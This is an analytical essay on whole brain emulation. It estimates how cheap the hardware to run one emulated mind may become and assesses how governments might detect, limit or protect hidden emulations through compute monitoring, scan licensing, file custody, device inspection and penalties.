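When hardware is the last requirement to be met, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers have kept improving in the meantime and overshoot can be very large. The most tightly clustered half of the scenarios stay below 1,000, but a quarter reach several billion and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. Sandberg questions how much weight the extreme cases deserve.

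An overshoot of 200 means that a million dollars of hardware could run 200 minds, or one mind per $5,000 laptop. In Sandberg's model, at least a tenth of the successful scenarios exceed that overshoot on the day the first emulation runs.

Including the cost of memory lowers these numbers. At $12 per gigabyte, the 2 petabytes needed for a compressed brain model cost $24 million, so overshoot today could not exceed 0.04. If memory prices fall tenfold every 14 years, that limit would reach 1 in about 2045 and 22 in 2064, Sandberg's median year. An overshoot in the billions would need either a much simpler brain model or a much cheaper kind of memory.

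Sandberg also estimated the energy an emulation would use by extrapolating the historical trend in computing per joule. In most scenarios the first emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production. Energy could hold back early emulations, particularly those that arrive as soon as the hardware allows. In scenarios where emulation comes late because neuroscience was the obstacle, emulations use very little power, which adds to the overshoot.

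That last result depends on efficiency continuing to improve without hitting a practical limit. After about 2050, more and more of Sandberg's curves reach or pass Landauer's limit, which only reversible computers could do. Conventional chips would reach the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for them much sooner. The model also samples energy efficiency and computing power independently, although a future with very powerful chips would probably have efficient ones too.

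### If hardware is not the last obstacle

Schons thinks the main obstacle to emulation today is data, not hardware, and guesses that the first human emulation could run by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later than that. If that is right, memory will have had decades to get cheaper by the time anyone has the data for an emulation. The table extends the current memory trend to four possible arrival dates.

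| First emulation arrives | Best laptop holds | Memory for one compressed brain model costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 560 GB | $5.5 million |
| 2048 | 4.8 TB | $650,000 |
| 2064 | 66 TB | $46,000 |
| 2098 | 18 PB | $170 |

In 2048 the first emulation would need a small machine room, not a data centre, and a distilled copy of 3 terabytes would already fit on a laptop, though someone would have to run the full emulation first to train the copy. By 2098 even the full emulation would fit in a laptop's memory, but the energy ceiling would keep it slow. The earliest emulations may be generic brains assembled from many people's data, as Schons expects. If copying a particular person takes another decade or two of research, the hardware needed to run that person's mind will be smaller still.

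Faster science has the opposite effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI will probably be able to do researchers' work within five to ten years, and estimates that emulation would take at least about another year after that. Scanning involves slow physical steps, but the analysis and much of the neuroscience could go very quickly. Memory factories take years to build, so a first emulation in the mid-2030s would probably still need thousands of data-centre chips. The same AI might find better kinds of memory, which the trend lines don't account for.

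How much warning people get also depends on whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning is the last to arrive. If hardware is last, emulations of small animals come first and show that the method works. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse's brain at 0.1% of the human number of synapses and expected a mouse emulation to be affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one. At the current rate of improvement in memory, a thousandfold difference would take 42 years to close. If neuroscience is last, Sandberg notes, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress and few people thought it worth watching. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for many emulations.

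## How detection weakens as the hardware per mind shrinks

A government that limits the number of running minds has to be able to find the ones nobody declared. At 20,000 H100s per mind this looks manageable, because the site would draw as much electricity as some 22,000 American homes. A mind on a laptop would draw about a tenth as much as one home. The argument that a limit then becomes unenforceable has four premises and a conclusion:

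1. Inspectors find undeclared minds by observing the hardware that runs them.
2. The signal they observe grows with the amount of hardware per mind.
3. That hardware will shrink to one ordinary consumer device.
4. Consumer devices are too numerous to inspect.
5. Inspectors therefore cannot find a single undeclared mind.

The best evidence on whether detection weakens as the hardware per mind shrinks comes from proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements, because inspectors would be looking for much the same hardware.

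### Hardware and people

Inspectors don't rely only on hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check whether countries follow rules on large-scale AI. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

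Evidence from people also weakens as the hardware shrinks. A large cluster needs electricians, cooling engineers, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk, while a mind on a laptop might involve only its owner. For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect their people-based methods to be unreliable for small-scale AI. This reasoning does not apply to controls on brain scans, stored files and the devices themselves, which work the same way however small the computer is.

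### What inspectors could observe

The table shows the detectable signs of running one mind on four sizes of machine. The figures for homes are based on an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

| Signal | 20,000 H100s | Server rack | Desktop | Laptop |
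|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 MW for the chips alone, 24 MW for the site | 140 kW | 800 W | 100 W |
| Equivalent in homes | 22,000 | 130 | Less than one | A tenth of one |
| Heat | Rows of cooling units outside the building | One large cooling unit | A small room heater | One person at rest |
| Building | A warehouse with heavy power lines | One room | A desk | A bag |
| Purchase | $600 million of specialised chips | A few million dollars, from few suppliers | A few thousand dollars, in a shop | A few thousand dollars, in a shop |
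| Traffic with the outside world | Depends on what the mind does | The same | The same | The same |

A computer's electricity use and heat output shrink in proportion to its hardware. Nearly all the power it uses turns into heat, so these are one signal that inspectors can look for in two places. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes finding sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then estimating their size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is especially useful. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers estimate a site's power use from the type of cooling and the number of units and fans.

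These methods work well on very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's data centre in Omaha has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing. Those sites must average more than 100,000 H100-equivalents each, at least five times what one mind would need. Epoch AI works from public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one method among several.

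As long as a mind needs specialised chips, sales records can help detect it, because even a small purchase is informative. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as well as data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, while more than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI. Once a mind can run on the chips people buy for games or office work, sales records give almost no evidence of what a buyer will use the chips for.

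External network traffic hardly depends on the size of the machine, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building. Only what the mind sends and receives crosses the walls, and a mind that talks and writes for a living sends no more than a person on a video call. This signal was weak to begin with, and shrinking the hardware doesn't weaken it much further.

### How small a cluster each method can find

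The most detailed estimate of where these methods stop working comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty and rates how useful each method would be for finding clusters of different sizes. This table gives the ratings for a government searching its own territory, with cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

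| Method | Very useful down to | Somewhat useful down to |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitoring electricity use | Not at any size | 10,000 |
| Tracking sales and supply | 1,000 | 16 |
| Physical inspections | 100 | 16 |
| Informants and interviews | 100 | 16 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Not at any size | 16 |

These are judgements, not measurements. The researchers rate none of the methods as useful for a single chip, partly because the treaty would let people keep small numbers of chips without declaring them. They describe clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

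*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later study, puts the limit in about the same place. It concludes that inspectors could find most sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners did not try to hide them, and that their chances fall sharply below that. If the owners do try to hide them, inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 20,000 chips per mind, a site of 100,000 could run five minds.

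### The smallest visible violation

The detection floor is the smallest amount of hidden computing that an inspection method would notice. Dividing it by the power one mind uses gives the smallest number of minds that inspectors could expect to see:

smallest visible violation = detection floor ÷ power per mind

For a floor of 1 megawatt and a mind on a 100-watt laptop, this is 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 minds. The table also uses a floor of 12 megawatts to match the limit of 10,000 H100s in *How to Catch a GPU*. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this many H100s draw 12 megawatts.

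| One mind runs on | Power per mind | Minds needed to reach 1 MW | Minds needed to reach 12 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 14 MW (chips alone) | 1 | 1 |
| Server rack | 140 kW | 8 | 86 |
| Desktop | 800 W | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Laptop | 100 W | 10,000 | 120,000 |

With a detection floor of 1 megawatt, a single cluster-sized mind is detectable, but a company could run nearly 10,000 laptop-sized minds in one building without reaching the floor. The formula also assumes that the minds share a site. Laptops normally sit in separate homes and offices, so no single meter measures their combined power.

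Power monitoring would stop revealing single minds long before consumer devices could run them, so the laptop is not the turning point, contrary to the original argument. The table shows that a mind needing one server rack is already far below either floor, and no home computer comes close to a rack.

The power needed to run one brain model may already be close to the 12-megawatt floor. The model that fills 20,000 H100s would also fit in about 80 of the newest racks, which together draw 11 megawatts, or slightly more than 12 with the site's cooling. If the memory a chip holds per watt keeps growing 20% a year, the power needed will fall to 1 megawatt around 2040. On current trends, the model could not fit in a laptop's memory until about 45 years later.

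Power per unit of arithmetic is falling faster. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 on 395 megawatts, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1,190 watts to 440. A 12-megawatt site would then hold 27,000 H100-equivalents, up from 10,000. If the detection threshold stays fixed in megawatts, the amount of computing power that can go undetected rises quickly.

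### Counting missing chips

Sales records also have a detection floor, the number of chips that inspectors cannot account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 20,000 chips per mind, that is enough to run 5 to 50 emulated minds.

At the assumed 3 terabytes, a compressed copy would fill 38 H100s, so the missing chips could hold between 2,600 and 26,000 copies. Compression could therefore increase the number of possible hidden minds 500-fold even if the number of untracked chips stayed the same.

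### Inspecting by sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors check a random sample of the world's AI chips, each of which would keep a log of what it had been running. A large AI training run uses many chips for weeks, so inspectors could detect it by finding only one of them.

The same reasoning applies to a mind. If a mind runs on *n* machines and inspectors check a fraction *f* of all machines of that kind, the chance that they miss every one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding the mind, they must check

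*f* = 1 − 0.1^(1/*n*)

The table applies this to the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents expected to exist at the end of 2026, treating each as one chip, and to a billion consumer computers. It uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

| One mind runs on | Machines of that kind | Checks for a 90% chance | Inspectors for one round a year |
|---|---|---|---|
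| 20,000 chips | 40 million | 4,600 | 5 |
| 72 chips | 40 million | 1.3 million | 1,300 |
| 1 chip | 40 million | 36 million | 36,000 |
| 1 consumer computer | 1 billion | 900 million | 900,000 |

For comparison, Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 in 2021 to check nuclear sites. The five inspectors needed for a cluster-sized mind are very few by that standard, but no government is likely to pay for nine hundred thousand, even though employing that many is physically possible. Home visits would also surely take longer than checks in a data centre.

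The calculation favors the inspectors because it assumes that they have a complete list of machines and that each machine's log is accurate. Sampling can't find chips missing from the list, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden sites.

### False alarms

A government could try testing computers remotely instead of visiting homes, for example through electricity data or software installed on each machine. But even a very accurate test that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent computers would flag a million of them among a billion.

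Suppose also that 10,000 of the billion computers run hidden minds and the test catches 99% of those. If *N* is the number of computers, *M* the number running minds, *t* the share of minds the test catches and *w* the share of innocent computers it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *tM* ÷ (*tM* + *w*(*N* − *M*))

= 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 flagged owners have done nothing wrong. If there is only one hidden mind, fewer than one flag in a million is correct. The same test would produce almost no false alarms at large sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and a 0.1% error rate would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms among them.

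A determined government could check a million false alarms. It would take 1,000 inspectors a year, at 1,000 checks each, while random sampling would need 900,000 inspectors. Justifying a million searches of innocent people's computers would be harder, since few courts would accept a 1% chance of guilt as grounds for a search.

A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would leave about 1,000 innocent computers and 9,800 guilty ones flagged, so 91% of the flags would be correct. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because any test based on how hard a machine works would flag a computer rendering video or running a local AI model all night. A 100-watt computer would also add only 9% to an average American home's electricity use, less than the ordinary difference between households.

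The test would also need access to a billion private computers. Shavit rejects enforcement of this kind as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", because it would mean policing how citizens use their own machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all and consider it morally undesirable even if they could. The claim that consumer devices are too numerous to inspect therefore depends partly on how much surveillance people should accept. A state that cared little about privacy could inspect many more.

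### Where current proposals draw the line

The proposals for AI agreements set very different limits.

| Proposal | What inspectors would monitor | Effect of better efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Samples of data-centre AI chips, with consumer devices exempt | Inspectors have to sample more chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | No fixed size, possibly sites of 5,000 chips | The amount of hardware to monitor grows |
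| Baker and colleagues | Uses of thousands of chips over several months | The threshold rises with the largest AI systems |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | The threshold has to fall threefold a year |

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own them. Under their proposal, governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

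The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict AI research, because they expect better algorithms to make the threshold ineffective otherwise. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level falls threefold each year, so the clusters that inspectors must watch shrink just as fast. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. In less than four and a half years, it would fall to the speed of the best laptop of 2026, about an eighth of an H100 by the same measure. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

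Baker and colleagues expect that a lower threshold would intrude on smaller clusters and consumer hardware. They also expect that inspectors, who rely on samples and approximate measurements, would struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They define large-scale computing by the needs of the most advanced AI systems, which keep growing. They avoid tying the threshold to current chips because today's industrial hardware may be consumer hardware some years later.

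Raising the threshold over time makes sense for AI, where the newest systems may be the most dangerous, but it suits emulation badly because the hardware one mind needs will fall. A threshold of thousands of chips would cover today's brain model, which needs 12,500 or more, but miss a compressed copy that needs 38.

Most of these proposals also focus on training AI systems, and an emulation may never go through a training run. Under the draft treaty, governments would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². The treaty defines training to include any process that improves an AI's parameters through "search/learning methods". It's unclear whether the learning an emulated mind does as it lives would count. If it did, a brain model running at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would pass the ban's threshold in 19 days, while one running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 32 years.

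Running a finished AI system is a closer comparison, and it's harder for inspectors to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that doing so takes relatively few chips, so checks on how chips are used would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that small AI models already run on personal laptops, and that governments might have to monitor such machines if the models were dangerous.

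The draft treaty's memory rule is the one most likely to detect a small mind. A 3-terabyte copy running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs the speed of only one H100, well under the limit of 16, but more than twice the permitted 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent illegal training spread across many small clusters, and they generally consider it less important than speed. For detecting minds, memory should probably take priority. The rule would not work indefinitely, though, because on current trends the best laptop will have 1,280 gigabytes by about 2040.

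*How to Catch a GPU* separates the search for hidden sites from the task of keeping known chips under supervision. A lower threshold doesn't by itself make the second task harder, because inspectors would do it chip by chip. The search for hidden sites is more likely to fail, and if it does, inspectors will see only the hardware that owners choose to show them.

Governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement that they can't check, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats as a main obstacle to cooperation. Its analysis deliberately assumes pessimistic technical and political conditions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research describes a paper on how states might lose the option to govern AI by delaying. They could lose the option to govern emulated minds in the same way if nobody registers the large machines while they are still easy to find.

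### Who gains from better efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a useful model of how cheaper computing spreads a technology. They treat the performance of an AI system, *p*, as depending on the money invested in training it, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ gives the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest investors can stay ahead. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

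Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time", because these investors tend to be the first to develop new and dangerous abilities. Before those abilities become widespread, governments can prepare defences or intervene in their spread.

This works less well for emulated minds. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose their advantage when performance has a ceiling, as it does for programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A faithful copy of a person has a similar ceiling, because it can at best match the original. Once a faithful copy is cheap, a large company can pay for more copies or faster ones, but its copies will be no better than anyone else's.

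Oversight of the largest owners can therefore limit how many minds one organisation runs. It does much less to protect a single mind run by someone who might mistreat it, because the access effect means more people can run such a mind every year.

### The size of a hidden population

The strongest reply to the unenforceability argument is that many small minds still need a lot of hardware in total. A million minds on a million laptops would draw 100 megawatts, and the laptops would cost $5 billion at $5,000 each. An organisation that gathered them in one place would be about as conspicuous as a large AI data centre, and one that spread them out would still have to buy the machines and employ people to maintain them. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone training AI on pooled gaming hardware on a large scale.

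The reply is convincing for an army of a million copied soldiers. It is much weaker for a company that replaces 1,000 employees with copies. A thousand laptops draw 100 kilowatts and cost $5 million, an ordinary purchase for a large firm. The reply also doesn't help if the million minds belong to a million different people, because their machines would be 0.1% of a billion computers, too few to notice in sales or electricity statistics.

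A scattered population has a different weakness, because each additional owner adds a chance of discovery. A visitor might see the screen, a relative might report the owner, or the owner might boast. Suppose each hidden mind has a one in 1,000 chance of being discovered in a year. Among 10,000 of them, about ten would be discovered every year, and the chance that none were would be less than one in 20,000. As with most laws, the authorities would know that people were breaking this one, and could prosecute some and perhaps deter others. But the owner of any particular mind would have about a 90% chance of keeping it secret for a century.

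## Controls that do not depend on the size of the computer

A cap on the total number of emulations can work despite some cheating, but protecting every mind from mistreatment requires catching every violator. Suppose a country caps its emulations at one million, 10,000 people each try to run an extra one in secret, and the authorities catch 99% of them. The 100 minds they miss raise the total by 0.01%, which makes no difference to wages, elections or the balance of power. But if the purpose is to stop owners from mistreating minds, up to 100 people are still in captivity, and an owner can make any of them relive the same day again and again.

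Governments can act in several ways that don't involve looking for hardware, and most of these serve one of the two purposes much better than the other.

### Rules for registered copies

Most writing on governing emulations concerns copies that are not hidden. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing permits under a quota. Someone who made exact copies of themselves might have to share their vote with them. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves as easily.

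Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human body. They focus on how to share resources with a vast population of digital minds, and their proposals don't address a mind hidden on a small machine. The rules would still discourage some secret copying, because an unregistered copy can't vote, draw benefits or sign a contract in its own name. A register costs little to run and removes the political reason for secret copying, but it doesn't help a copy whose owner wants only its labour or company.

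*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes an economy of emulations, which he calls ems. Hanson thinks that strong global coordination could limit copying, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is "hard to manage". Most of the ems in the book live in a few dense, hot cities full of specialised hardware, so the book does not focus on private laptops. Its most relevant estimate is that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. Almost anyone could then afford to run a very slow mind. But a slow mind has as many synapses to store as a fast one, so the estimate can hold only if many slow minds share the same processors and keep their data on cheap disks.

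Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but expects little profit in it. In a competitive market with unlimited copying, wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, so an owner who pays only for the hardware saves almost nothing. This is a good argument in the world Hanson describes, but if a government limits the number of copies, wages stay well above the cost of hardware and a secret copy earns its owner the difference. The argument also doesn't apply to an owner who wants a victim, or one particular person, rather than profit.

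### Scanning

Nobody can emulate a person without scanning that person's brain, and present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians have to preserve it chemically and then image all of it in enough detail to show individual synapses. They can cut it into thin slices for electron microscopes, or use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses.

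Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would take about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 240,000 microscope-years. The next table gives the equipment needed to finish in four years.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a four-year scan | Cost of the microscopes |
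|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 240,000 | 60,000 | At least $30 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at its present speed | 900,000 | 225,000 | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Expansion microscopy with the fastest light microscopes | 16,000 | 4,000 | $0.7–1 billion |

The last row is a projection, because those microscopes exist but nobody has yet made them sharp enough for this work. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of them, costing $3–4 billion, and well over 1,000 laboratory workers. A secret project with 100 microscopes would need 160 years.

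The images would also take up about 10²¹ bytes, enough to fill more than 30 million of the largest hard drives, although a project could extract the wiring and delete the images as it went.

A government could therefore control scanning by watching for orders of microscopes and chemicals, for a large trained staff, and for the preserved brain itself. This would cost little, because so few places could do the work. A licence requirement for imaging more than one cubic centimetre of any human brain, less than a thousandth of the whole, would hardly affect current research, since the largest sample imaged at this resolution is a thousand times smaller.

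However, scanning is getting cheaper quickly. The Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron, and could take 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough, thanks to better expansion methods, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does the checking. At that price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would cost $240 billion. Another fall by the same factor would bring that down to $1–3 billion, which some individuals could afford.

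Controlling scans does almost nothing to limit the total number of minds, because one scan can supply any number of copies. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. Even if a licensing office approved only those 1,000 scans and enforced its rules perfectly, billions of minds could still be running.

Recording every scan is more useful against abuse, because the record would include everyone whose copy could be a victim. Anyone who refuses to be scanned would have no copy to abuse. The exceptions are minds that developers assemble from many people's data. These would not be copies of any one person, so they would not be on the record.

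### Custody of the files

After the scan, a government could require licensed operators to hold every copy of the file, keep logs of who opens it, and limit how much data can leave the building. A full brain model would be hard to steal because of its size. A file of 2 petabytes would take about six months to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Compressing a mind enough to run on a laptop would also make it easy to steal, since a trained copy of 3 terabytes would take less than seven hours to send over the same connection, or would fit on one portable drive.

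Custody has to work every year at every site, because nobody can recall a file once it is out. If each of *n* operators has a chance *p* of leaking in any year, the chance of no leak in *T* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If each of ten operators has a one in 1,000 chance of a leak each year, the chance of no leak in 50 years is 61%. With 100 operators, it is less than 1%.

A thief could steal a brain model in 2048, when running it takes a machine room, and keep it until a cheaper machine can run it. Encrypting the file helps only if the encryption stays unbroken for as long as the thief is willing to keep the file. Operators could also lock each file to a particular chip, as makers of game consoles do with games, but hackers have eventually broken the protections on most consoles.

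Owners and the minds themselves have strong reasons to guard the files. Most of Hanson's ems fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery and the exposure of their secrets. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. It adds that a set of copies may live off the skills they share, and that a state could lose much of its wealth in one theft. A Gizmodo article that draws on Sandberg's views raises the possibility of bootleg minds and of disputes over who owns a brain scan. Such disputes matter for custody because the legal owner would decide who else may hold the file.

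Two habits of Hanson's ems would make custody of their files harder. They can afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, or about 100,000 a year, and any complete backup is a copy of the person. Some ems also let anyone copy and run them. One such em is enough to defeat custody as a way to limit the number of copies, since anybody could then run as many as their machines allowed. Custody would still protect everyone who kept their file private.

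Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors' time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. The paper doesn't propose a way to find hidden minds, but the danger it describes grows as the hardware shrinks, because a thief who could break into ordinary laptops could run stolen minds on them without buying any machines.

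They also tentatively favour developing emulation with open methods and free software, provided the computers running emulations can be made secure. If the computers can't be secured, openness may add to the danger, because it would give anyone who stole an emulated mind the program needed to run it.

### Checks inside private devices

Once a file has escaped and fits on a consumer machine, the machine itself is the most direct place to look. Among writers on emulation, Bostrom and Shulman address this case most directly. They want society to oversee every computer powerful enough to run a digital mind, and would allow monitoring of people's own machines, because an owner could imprison, copy, mistreat or kill a mind unseen. They suggest something like child protection services. They offer these proposals "very tentatively", and a reply in the discussion of *Comment on Propositions Concerning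 Digital Minds and Society* describes their document as a working outline left over from an abandoned book.

The closest real attempt to check private devices was Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, for iPhones to compare users' pictures with a list of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the pictures to iCloud. Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made harmless pictures that had the same fingerprints as other pictures. Privacy groups objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and that owners couldn't check what the list contained. Apple postponed the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022.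 A 2022 European Commission proposal to have messaging services look for child abuse images met many of the same objections.

The same method might work quite well for known minds. A brain model has billions of neurons, so a program could take fingerprints of the wiring in hundreds of regions and flag a model only if most of them matched. Learning would change synapse strengths quickly but much of the wiring more slowly, so a stolen copy might stay recognisable for years. If governments also controlled scanning, the list of fingerprints could cover nearly everyone. A trained copy would be harder to recognise, since its owner could retrain it into a network with different parameters and similar behaviour.

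Such a check would also be easy to avoid. Apple's check covered only pictures being uploaded to iCloud, so anybody could escape it by turning iCloud off. The owner of a hidden mind could install a different operating system or keep an old computer. Preventing this would mean building the check into every new processor and forbidding people to alter their own machines, and old computers would take a decade or more to wear out.

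American cases on searching homes closely resemble the problem of finding a hidden emulated mind. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. They pointed a thermal camera at his house from across the street and found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the images, tips from informants and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that using the camera was a search, which normally requires a warrant. The majority's rule covers devices that the general public doesn't use and that reveal details of a home that police could otherwise learn only by going in. The dissenters thought that anyone was free to notice heat leaving a house.

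A laptop gives off too little heat for the thermal camera ruling to matter directly, but a program that reads the contents of a home computer reveals far more than a heat reading of the walls. But part of the majority's concern was that the camera also picked up innocent activity, such as somebody taking a bath. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the court allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog could reveal only something that nobody has a right to possess. A test that detected only hidden minds could be defended on similar grounds. Using it at the front door of a home might still count as a search, since the court decided in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that bringing such a dog onto a porch to investigate the home was one.

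Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that comes close to this. It would be a digital mind that has full access to the computer, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then forgets everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. Hanson describes the same idea with "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and ends afterwards. Police spurs could study private information and report only violations. In a stricter version, the spurs work inside a sealed "safe" that lets out a single bit, a yes or a no.

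Inspecting a billion consumer computers for one hour each per year would keep about 114,000 emulated inspectors busy around the clock. Each inspector could instead run on the computer it was inspecting, since by assumption that computer can run a mind, and the owner would lose an hour's use of it. But the owner would control that computer and could show the inspector false data. The scheme also raises a welfare question if the inspectors can feel anything, because it would create and delete a billion of them a year. Hanson expects ems to see deletion as a stretch of time they choose not to remember, but others may well call it death.

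The privacy problem also remains, because an inspector that reports only violations still reports whatever the government defines as a violation. Bostrom and Shulman mention that minimum wage, gambling and drug laws might one day apply inside computers too. A government that had put an inspector in every home could use a software update to change what the inspectors look for.

Encryption may defeat the inspector, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that it could make some things easier to hide. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected to the idea of a universal inspector on this ground and also cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it does a particular thing. This rules out a perfect inspector, but virus scanners face the same limit and are still useful.

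The objection from encryption is stronger. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so an inspector would see only data that looks random. It currently slows most programs by a factor of thousands or more, which would make a hidden worker useless. Someone could still use it for cruelty, because a mind that runs slowly can still suffer. Some processors also encrypt a running program's memory with little loss of speed. This feature protects companies that rent computers from others, but it could also shut out an inspector.

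A cap alone can't justify checks this intrusive, since a few hidden minds don't threaten it. The case for the checks depends on how common the abuse of single minds turns out to be.

### Penalties, informants and the mind itself

A government could also make it a serious crime to run an emulated mind in secret, and wait for evidence to surface. This costs little and intrudes only on suspects, but it catches few people. To deter someone who cares only about money, a fine has to exceed the yearly gain divided by the yearly chance of discovery. If a hidden worker saves a company $50,000 a year and the chance of discovery is one in 1,000, the fine must be more than $50 million. A large company could pay that much and would fear the fine, but an individual couldn't pay it and would have to be threatened with prison instead.

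Liability could also fall on whoever let the file escape. The evidence might be unusually good, because a copy remembers its life up to the moment of copying. Two licensed copies of one person soon have different memories, so a rescued mind could often tell investigators which copy it came from and roughly when the theft happened. A custodian who knew this would have a strong reason to report a leak early.

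Informants work best against organisations. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and a similar reward could tempt an employee of a company that ran 1,000 secret copies to report it. Someone running one mind at home may have no accomplice who could report them. Child protection, the model that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, depends heavily on teachers, doctors and neighbours who see the child. A hidden mind would have no such contact with outsiders, and nobody would report an extra copy missing.

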